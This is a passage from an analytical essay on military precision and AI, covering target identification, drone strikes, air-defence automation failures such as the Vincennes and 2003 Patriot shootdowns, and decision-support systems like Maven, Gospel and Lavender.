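Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent adds about three correct hits, while raising identification from 80 to 90 per cent adds nearly ten. Each percentage point adds almost the same number of correct hits in either case, but identification matters more here because it can improve by 20 points and accuracy by only five. Better aim also slightly increases the number of wrong targets hit, from 19 to 19.8, because the weapon also hits more often when its user has misidentified the target.

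For the bombers of 1943, by contrast, accuracy was a bigger problem than identifying targets. A ball-bearing factory is hard to confuse with anything else, so suppose the planners identified 95 per cent of their targets correctly and the crews hit 20 per cent of them. Perfect identification would have added one correct hit in a hundred, while doubling the accuracy would have added 19. Norden was therefore working on the right problem for his time. Most of that improvement in accuracy has since been made, so a small further gain would not bring the same humanitarian benefit today, even if an arms maker promises it.

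The example leaves out bystanders near a correct target, who are safer with better aim and smaller warheads. It also counts all wrong targets equally, though one may be an empty shed and another a family home.

### Drones and mistaken identity

Drones ought to help with identification as well as aim, since their crews can watch a target for hours before firing. But in some American strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere, known as "signature strikes", the attackers did not know who the people on the ground were and judged only that their behaviour fitted a pattern of terrorist activity. A review of *Drone Warfare*, a book by the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps, gives this as a reason a highly accurate weapon can still raise doubts about whether attackers are telling combatants from civilians. A commentator writing for the Carnegie Council pointed to growing collateral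 damage in Afghanistan and Pakistan and called drones "a very blunt weapon" in practice.

Long observation does not always correct a mistake. On 29 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone hit a car in Kabul with a missile. Officers had followed the driver for about eight hours and believed that he was moving a bomb for Islamic State. He in fact worked for an American aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Once the officers suspected him, they seem to have taken hours of ordinary errands as further evidence.

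Cases like this show how accurate weapons can kill civilians, but not how often they do. Official figures on drone strikes are a poor guide. A press article reposted by Innovation Toronto notes serious questions about whether American officials have understated civilian deaths. If officers mistake a farmer for a fighter, they may also record him as a fighter after he is killed, which leaves his death out of the civilian count.

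### The duty to use the more precise weapon

If a commander has two weapons that would destroy the same enemy headquarters, and loses nothing by using the more precise one, there is no good reason to use the one that would kill more civilians nearby. This moral argument is similar in spirit to the rules on precautions in attack, which Markham and Schmitt note were set out in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Unlike the duty to protect one's own soldiers, it concerns people on the other side.

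Supporters often treat precision as a reason to welcome the weapon itself. The New Atlantis' *The Moral Case for High-Tech Weapons* describes precision weapons as "a more moral way to target enemies". Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh argue that humanitarians should welcome drones because their precision allows a new level of caution, according to the summary in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012). Strawser told a reporter that using drones against terrorists might be obligatory because drones are better at identifying and hitting targets.

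The argument is very strong when the attack will happen anyway, but weaker when precision makes the attack possible. The New Atlantis gives the example of a missile fired at a single apartment in a crowded building. With the bombs of 1943, a commander who cared about the neighbours could not have attacked that apartment. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, so a weapon that does less harm makes more attacks lawful. The total number of civilian deaths may therefore rise even if each attack is defensible.

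### Kaag and Kaufman's criticism

Kaag and another philosopher, Whitley Kaufman, argued that technical skill was starting to replace moral justification. They thought ethicists found this hard to criticise because "the development of these weapons is made in the name of ethics". *Navigating Critical Ethical Dilemmas of the Advancement of Military Technology* (Dash and Jagannath, 2026) uses this remark as its epigraph.

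Kaag (2008), in *Another Question Concerning Technology*, had already set out much of the reasoning. Guided weapons make it possible to discriminate between soldiers and civilians, but people still have to make the distinction. When officials assume that a precise strike is an ethical one, they go from describing what a weapon can do to claiming that they are right to use it. He cites Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, who boasted in 2003 that American forces could destroy a tank under a bridge without damaging the bridge. Even if that was true, it had no bearing on whether the United States should have invaded Iraq.

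In *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, Kaag and Kreps illustrate the mistake with Plato's story of Gyges, who used a ring of invisibility to murder a king. The ring let him slip past the guards, so he ran little risk and caused no collateral damage, but it was still murder. They also quote Leon Panetta, who as director of the CIA in 2009 called drones "very precise and very limited in terms of collateral damage". His statement combines a claim about aim with a claim about who dies, but who dies also depends on whether targets are correctly identified.

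Kaag claims that the definition of the enemy has become vaguer as weapons have become more precise, and that the two changes are connected. Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague* quotes a passage in which he and Kreps give "terrorist", "enemy combatant" and "contingent threat" as examples of vague terms.

One reply comes from John Yoo, a lawyer who defended the American killing of Saddam Hussein's sons in 2003. He argued that an enemy's commanders are legitimate targets and that a precise attack on them is not an assassination. Kaag answers that this assumes we already know who the enemy is. It was easy to identify Saddam's sons as enemies, but it is much harder to tell whether a stranger whose movements look suspicious is one.

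Strawser's better defence is that his argument is conditional. He told the same reporter that one must first ask whether the cause is just. Someone who reasons in this order is not confusing skill with justification. Kaag himself accepts that guided weapons help to avoid catastrophic collateral damage, and his criticism applies to officials who skip the first question.

The history of bombing also counts against the claim that precise weapons make the definition of the enemy vaguer. General Ira Eaker, who commanded the Eighth Air Force in 1943, wrote in January 1945 that the air force should never let history convict it of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man in the street". Hull reports that Eaker later admitted he had always thought civilians who supported their leaders shared the responsibility of soldiers, and that the man who builds a weapon is as responsible as the man who carries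 it. Eaker held this very broad definition of the enemy when bombs were landing hundreds of feet from their targets. Inaccurate weapons gave airmen a motive to widen the definition, since cities were what they could hit. Kaag's evidence, mostly speeches from the War on Terror, shows that vague language and precise weapons can coexist, but not that one caused the other.

Kaag's narrower point still holds, and it has a practical use. He cites the philosopher David Rodin, who proposes that the stronger side in an unequal war should carry a heavier burden of proof about its targets. Rodin would put ambiguous targets off limits, along with facilities that serve both the army and important civilian needs. This rule concerns identifying targets, which a precise weapon does not help with.

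### Software that recognises targets

AI image recognition is meant to help identify targets correctly. Developers train a program on labelled pictures, adjusting millions of numerical weights until it sorts new pictures correctly. The program then labels objects on a screen as vehicles, buildings or people. If it raised correct identification from 80 to 90 per cent in the example above, it would save more people than any further improvement in the bomb. The humanitarian case for such software could therefore be much stronger than the case for the bombsight.

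In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the best programs often outperform people at specific image tasks when the new pictures closely resemble the training pictures. They also report that Avengers, a Ukrainian system, identifies 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That is a large number, but we cannot judge the system's accuracy without knowing how many identifications are false.

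The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, describes two ways in which such programs have gone wrong. Researchers deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then sorted sixty new photographs by looking for snow. Many of the graduate students who saw its results trusted it until the researchers explained what it was doing. In another test, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered the colours of a turtle so that Google's software took it for a rifle. Both demonstrations date from the 2010s, and image recognition has improved greatly since. They are still relevant to war because an enemy will try to fool the software, and a program can do well in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, much as bombardiers did well over painted circles.

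Identifying a target also takes more than recognising an object. French tells of an American colonel in Somalia in 1992 who was ordered to destroy three enemy tanks near a poor civilian community. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his men urged him to fire. He hesitated, and children climbed out of the hatches. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight. Software that labelled them as tanks would have been correct, as would software that labelled the Red Cross warehouses as buildings. French adds that the kind of error matters as well as the number, so a program that makes fewer mistakes than people may still be unacceptable if its mistakes fall mainly on one group.

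### The Australian experiments

The Australian researchers studied whether labels on a screen change what people do. Armies assume that such labels reduce mistakes and improve ethical decisions, but the researchers wrote that there was no evidence of this yet. In August and September 2024 they tested 81 officer cadets, 54 in one round and 27 in another. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol and watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The cadet moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Some clips had a correct label of the sort AI would produce, some had a wrong one and some had none.

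The cadets made the correct decision 77.6 per cent of the time in the first round. The labels made no significant difference, so the researchers blurred and darkened the footage for the second round to make the labels more useful. Correct decisions fell to 69.4 per cent, and the labels still had no significant effect.

The cadets needed help judging whether to shoot. In the researchers' statistical model, when a man in uniform had a wrong label beside him, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if he held a rifle but 32 per cent if he held an oddly shaped camera, even in clear footage. Most cadets would therefore have shot the man with the camera. They also remained confident when they were wrong.

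Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both the ethical alarm and the optimism about such software may be unfounded, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. This is a reasonable reading, but the experiment is weak evidence of how a good system would perform. With only 27 cadets in the blurred round, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The cadets were under no time pressure, and several found the clips too slow. Most importantly, the experiment showed cadets wrong labels as often as correct ones. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which was sensible because a label that is right half the time is useless for telling a camera from a rifle.

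The researchers suggest setting the software's reliability at 80 per cent in future tests. A gunner who accepted every label from such a system would identify targets correctly 80 per cent of the time, as in the worked example. To reach 90 per cent, he would have to catch half of the software's mistakes without overruling any of its correct labels.

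## Operators as parts of the weapon, from drill to air defence

A gunner who accepts every label from his software does little more than connect the machine that chooses a target to the gun that fires at it. Several historians think soldiers have often been in this position. They argue that armies and engineers have fitted people to machines as well as machines to people. If they are right, the precedent premise is doubtful, because some devices that armies accepted in the past did not extend the people who used them.

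### Musket drill

In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the American historian William McNeill traced modern drill to Maurice of Nassau, who led the Dutch army in the 1590s. Musketeers had to handle gunpowder and a burning cord while standing close together. Maurice divided loading and firing into 42 movements, gave each a word of command, and made his soldiers practise until they moved together. One rank could then fire and walk to the rear to reload while the next rank fired.

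Drill made the unit's fire steadier, but an officer now told each man when to load, where to point and when to shoot. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault examined a French regulation of 1766 that prescribed how a soldier should hold his musket at each moment. He argued that such drill joined body and weapon into one mechanism. Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, argued in *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) that the first great machines consisted of people, in the labour gangs that built the pyramids and in the armies of ancient kings.

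Mumford's example limits what the thesis can show about weapons, because his ancient armies needed no advanced equipment. A hunter with the same musket as Maurice's soldiers chose his own target and when to fire. The soldier lost two of Licklider's four functions, the initiative and the criterion, to his officer rather than to his gun. McNeill also thought that men gained something from drill, and he remembered enjoying marching in time with everyone else as an American conscript in 1941.

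In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz applies the thesis to military AI. She takes the word "co-machinistic" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who used it for people who adapt themselves to how machines work. In her view, military AI replaces human thinking with a faster kind of information processing rather than amplifying it, and officers who adopt its standards of speed and efficiency lose their skill at moral judgment. She also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act too fast for people to gather the information they need to intervene.

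### Hitting a moving aircraft

Wiener had worked on the control of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Gunners had to aim a heavy gun ahead of a bomber to hit it. If the shell took 20 seconds to arrive and the bomber flew at 150 metres per second, the bomber would travel three kilometres in that time.

1. Tracking: follow the aircraft for long enough to measure its position, height, speed and direction.
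2. Predicting: calculate where it will be when the shell arrives.
3. Aiming: point the gun so that the shell reaches that place, allowing for wind, air pressure and the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel.
4. Fusing: make the shell burst near the aircraft, since a direct hit is unlikely.

Prediction is difficult because the aircraft's future position and the shell's flight time depend on each other. An aircraft at position P with velocity v will be at P + vt after t seconds, where t is the time the shell needs to reach that point. A director, the computer that controlled the guns, adjusted t until it matched the shell's flight time to the predicted position. The calculation usually assumed that the aircraft would keep flying straight.

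In the directors Sperry built before the war, people did some of the computer's internal work. An operator watched two pointers on a dial and turned a handwheel to keep them together, which passed a number from one part of the machine to another. At the guns, other men turned the barrel until the gun's pointers matched the director's. These men are the best evidence for the counter-thesis, because they supplied none of Licklider's four functions and did not need to see the aircraft.

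Machines gradually took over these jobs. *1944 Automatic Gun Director* (2024), a summary of a wartime magazine article, describes a system in which operators kept an aircraft in the crosshairs of two telescopes for a few seconds while a computer predicted its position and the gun aimed automatically. Clymer's *The Mechanical Analog Computers of Hannibal Ford and William Newell* describes mechanical computers that aimed the US Navy's guns and set the time fuses on their shells. Bell Labs then developed an electronic director, the M9, which the army used with a new radar, the SCR-584, that could follow an aircraft by itself once an operator had pointed it at the target. The guns fired shells with proximity fuses, small radio devices that set off the shell when it came near an aircraft, so nobody had to set a timer. Wikipedia's *M9 gun director* calls the combination the most effective anti-aircraft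 system the Allies had. Its crew still chose the target and decided whether to fire.

*Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) traces the engineering behind these systems. The American committee that funded the wartime research paid for psychological models of human operators as well as radars and predictors. An operator who sees a gap between his crosshairs and the target, and turns a wheel to close it, does the same job as a feedback device, so engineers could analyse the two together. But Mindell, who had built undersea robots before he became a historian, had learned that a machine never simply takes over a person's task. Each time, engineers later discovered unexpected gains and problems.

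He also disputes Mumford's choice of the clock as the typical machine of the industrial age. He prefers the steam engine with its governor, which measures the engine's speed and corrects it, much as a coxswain watches a boat's course and corrects the rowers. The comparison helps with the counter-thesis because the coxswain and rowers are all parts of the boat, but only the coxswain steers. The men who matched pointers were like the rowers. Full automation eliminated their jobs and left the crew with work closer to the coxswain's, so people were most like machine parts when the director was only half automatic.

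### SAGE and the captains who would not switch on

After the war, the US Air Force applied the same idea on a much larger scale to defend North America against Soviet bombers. The Semiautomatic Ground Environment (SAGE) sent data from a radar network to direction centres, where computers helped operators track, identify and intercept aircraft, according to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019). An operator selected an aircraft by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at its mark on a screen. Officers compared its track with the flight plans of expected aircraft to decide whether it was hostile. They also chose which fighters or missiles to send, and the computer then calculated a course to the target.

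SAGE's operators therefore kept the criterion and much of the initiative, while the computer did most of the integration. But the computer also suggested courses of action, as Licklider noted in 1960. He thought one of the most important jobs for people in such systems was to handle events too improbable for anyone to have programmed a response. Each is rare, but he warned that their combined probability is often too large to ignore. This division of labour is sensible, though it leaves operators with the hardest cases and little practice at them.

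Some officers took their new ships to sea and refused to turn on the Naval Tactical Data System, the US Navy's first digital battle system. ETHW's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a history by one of the people involved, describes how the developers tried to persuade them. The developers said the system was an aid to judgment and promised, truthfully, that it would never fire the ship's weapons on its own. They did not mention that the officers had little choice about using it, since anyone who refused would probably lose his post at once.

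### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that could track many aircraft at once but could not tell what type they were. To help identify them, the crew used "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft answers with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

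Engineers later reconstructed the flight second by second from the ship's data tapes, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the results. The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, 27 minutes late. It stayed inside its airway, climbed steadily and gave only a Mode III transponder reply. When the missiles hit, it was at 13,500 feet and 383 knots. The ship's crew believed they had fired at an F-14 fighter diving towards them, and reported it as descending, at 7,800 feet and 445 knots.

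The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of an error with the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His device picked up replies only from a set distance, which he had to change by hand, so it kept picking up replies from Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew towards the ship. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. He received one Mode II reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, and somebody attached that label to the airliner on the ship's large screens. The main computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

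The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. Each console had a small readout that could, but the captain, Will Rogers, had focused his display on a battle with Iranian gunboats and relied on what others told him about the aircraft. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly called out, eventually shouting, that it was descending. His own readout would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread the falling distance as the altitude, or that his listeners had confused the two. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Rogers's air warfare adviser passed on the report without checking the readout in front of him. He explained that he had worked with these people and had no reason to doubt them.

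Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. He knew waiting could be deadly, because a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 of its crew.

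Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered the errors one at a time and doubted that any had been critical. He argued that an attacker might also send a civil code, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have come down to attack. He is right about each error separately, but together they made an ambiguous aircraft look like a fighter on an attack run. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

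When the inquiry's first results leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry had blamed the operators. That verdict is partly fair, because the data were largely right and people misread them, but the design made both mistakes easier. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary also promised psychological tests for Aegis operators.

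### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and launchers that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) worked with the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he reports that an engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

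On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software recognised such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them.

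The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that the missiles fired themselves.

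The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and launched. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

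After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could check again before anything fired. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

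The Washington Post (2004) reported a simpler finding by Central Command, that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged a jet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

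In Licklider's terms, people and software divided the work differently in the three cases.

| | USS Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Captain and crew | Software raised the alarm, crew chose to launch | Software raised the alarm and fired once the launchers were ready |
| Direction | Crew, until launch | Crew, until launch | Software |
| Integration | Crew, mostly by voice | Software | Software |
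| Criterion | Captain, within his orders | Software's definition of an anti-radiation missile | Software's definition of a ballistic missile |

The Patriot crews were close to what Licklider called a humanly extended machine. The crew of the Vincennes were not, because they supplied all four functions, but they still shot down an airliner. A person can therefore satisfy the control premise and still make a terrible decision, which gives defenders of automation a good argument.

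### The case for automatic defence

Hawley supports automation where people would be too slow. He thinks intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for an operator to control each step, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Automatic guns had already proved effective in 1944. The Computer History Museum describes the M9 as especially successful against the V-1, a pilotless German flying bomb. *制御技術の歴史* (2021), a Japanese paper on a later book by Mindell, notes that the V-1 was fast but that its simple movements made it an ideal target for automatic fire control.

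Restricting automation also carries risks. After the loss of the F/A-18 and its pilot, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of these missiles.

This defence of automation is convincing for missiles but does not justify how the Army used Patriot around friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But it had only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friends. When real targets are very rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of shots mistaken. The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited heavy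 missile attacks but were a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

The accuracy of the Aegis data also gives defenders of automation only partial support. It suggests that a machine might have judged better than the crew, but only on the facts Aegis recorded. The system recorded that the aircraft was climbing but had no data on who was aboard or what the pilot intended. An attacker could easily have exploited a rule that made it ignore every climbing aircraft.

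### What AI advice has in common with air defence

In these cases, the crews had little time mainly because something seemed to be flying at them. An officer who reviews proposed targets at a headquarters is usually not in such danger and can often wait for more information, but his commanders can put him under similar time pressure by asking for speed. At the pace army leaders want from Maven, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision, only slightly more than the Patriot crew had.

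The "F-14" label on the Vincennes' screens rested on one stray reply, and the missile symbol on the Patriot's screen rested partly on the absence of a reply. Neither label showed how weak its evidence was. AI software that marks a building as a command post can mislead in the same way, so its display should show the evidence beside the label, especially any evidence against it. AI may also make mistakes harder to investigate. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but a program that has learned to classify targets from examples may contain no such rule to read.

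Hawley's conclusions about training apply almost unchanged to people who review targets. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. Before 2003 the Army drilled its Patriot crews in routine procedures and gave them too little practice with cases that the software might get wrong. This encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone who reviews targets all day faces a different strain, because the decisions arrive steadily. He may also get less feedback, since an army soon learns that it has shot down an allied aircraft but may never find out that it has bombed the wrong house.

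Lawful targets are also rare among the buildings and people in a war zone, so a program that examines every building and person could produce many false alarms even if it is right about nearly all of them. Officers need to know what share of its suggested targets are wrong, which can be much higher than its overall error rate.

In Patriot's automatic mode, the system can fire if the operator does nothing. Software that only makes recommendations does not carry this danger, as long as an officer must approve each strike. Procedure can weaken that safeguard, however. The officer who ordered the launchers readied did not realise that the order would release a missile. A similar problem arises in a headquarters if an officer approves a list of targets as a plan and others treat his approval as permission to strike.

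On the Vincennes, the captain had the authority to hold fire, but he relied on his air-warfare adviser to assess the crew's reports, and the adviser passed on the false report that the aircraft was descending without checking it. Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important reports, particularly those that change the assessment of a target just as the captain is about to fire. A headquarters that uses AI could adopt the same rule. It would add little delay if it applied only to new information that made an officer ready to strike a previously doubtful target.

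## AI that advises commanders: does it improve their decisions?

American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces have used decision-support software to help choose targets in recent wars. Its supporters say it makes commanders' decisions better as well as faster. Whether they are right depends partly on what the software does. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. They discuss software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets separately, though the Maven Smart System does both.

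### From sensor data to a strike plan

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays Shashank Joshi's outline of how American planners choose targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the units that fly the missions.

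Maven can help with most of this work:

1. **Fusing data.** Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders would otherwise consult eight or nine systems, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
2. **Detecting objects.** Image-recognition models search pictures and video for things such as vehicles and ships. Maven began with this job in 2017 because American drones were filming more than analysts could watch, over four million hours by 2019. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe a screen on which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones.
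3. **Nominating and ranking targets.** The software compares what it has detected with intelligence databases, suggests targets and sorts them by type or importance.
4. **Matching weapons.** It proposes a munition and the friendly unit in the best position to strike.
5. **Drafting plans.** It suggests courses of action, including the direction of attack. Once a person approves a strike, it can send the target data and the order to fire to an artillery unit.
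6. **Assessing results.** It reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

How much of Licklider's criterion the officer sets depends on how he asks the software to rank targets. He sets it himself if he asks for missile launchers in order of their distance from his troops, but he leaves some of it to the software if he asks only for the most important targets.

AI suits some of these jobs better than others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that choosing the weapons and tactics for an air strike still takes experienced people, and they doubt that software can do it reliably. They expect AI to do very well at assigning aircraft to missions, since parcel companies already use algorithms to solve a similar problem every day.

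### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI tools could cut work that takes hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any system. In April he told reporters that his teams used AI every day and that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

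These statements establish that the command used AI to sort information, and they include its promise about who decides, but they do not show how much the AI helped. Cooper's written testimony to Congress, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), reports more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day, and does not mention AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

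Accounts of the role of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, are less certain and partly conflict. Palantir's system has included Claude since late 2024. Two unnamed people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a report partly reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Klare likewise writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category and rank them. Defense One, citing Joshi, reports that Claude connects Maven's other models and makes them easier to use, but does not itself recommend targets.

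Both accounts could be true. If an officer asks Claude for a ranked list of missile batteries, other models may have found the batteries while Claude only assembled the answer. Who chose the ranking criteria matters more, but that information is missing from all of these accounts. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use its model, and has turned to OpenAI and other companies. Anything the military learned about Claude's typical mistakes may not apply to its replacements.

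### Gospel and Lavender

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two systems in Gaza that attracted much more criticism. Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender helps identify people.

In 2022 the IDF's chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that a unit using AI had identified as many targets in a month as the military previously had in a year. By the IDF's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, about 430 a day. The IDF (2024) disputed press reports that the two systems select targets autonomously. It says that they help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets.

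The most serious claims, summarised by Nadibaidze and colleagues, come from unnamed Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas's armed wing or Islamic Jihad. Officers reportedly checked a sample of the names for two weeks, found that 90 per cent were correct, and then began to treat the list almost as an order, spending seconds on each name. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify these accounts, and quoted the IDF's denial that it uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

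Later reporting supports part of the officers' story. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. Many civilians also change address often in wartime. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* states that nobody has been able to document when and where the military used the tools, or what other intelligence it combined them with.

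*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that Lavender recommended 37,000 people. If the reported accuracy of 90 per cent held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The article argues that such a list could still be a useful starting point if the IDF had enough analysts to investigate each name. This is a fair defence of the software, but the benefit then depends on the labour that the software is supposed to save.

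David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules. One such rule is the score at which a name goes on the target list. According to IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, a high threshold reduces the risk of killing civilians by mistake, while a low one can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. People do choose the threshold, as Omand says, but a commander who wants more targets can get thousands by lowering it slightly, which was impossible when analysts had to build each case by hand.

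### The case for AI advice

According to their makers and users, these systems relieve staff of dull work, show commanders more of the battlefield, speed up decisions and help protect civilians. The first benefit is the best supported, and its most famous example is the 18th Airborne Corps's claim to have 20 people doing the work of 2,000.

AI probably also helps commanders see more. Officials said in 2024 that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people had checked its recommendations. Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency in charge of Maven's image recognition, said that its models matched or exceeded people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. He was not a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible. However, it only concerns finding objects, and a commander also has to decide which of them he may attack.

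Ukraine is the most sympathetic example because its army is defending the country against a larger invader. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that Griselda, a Ukrainian system, gathers information from satellites, drones, social media and hacked Russian databases, and passes it on within 28 seconds. Up to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use another program, Kropyva, which sends a target's coordinates from a tablet to the nearest battery. It is unclear how much AI some Ukrainian programs contain, and experts have called some of them traditional software. Part of the advantage credited to AI may therefore come from sharing information quickly.

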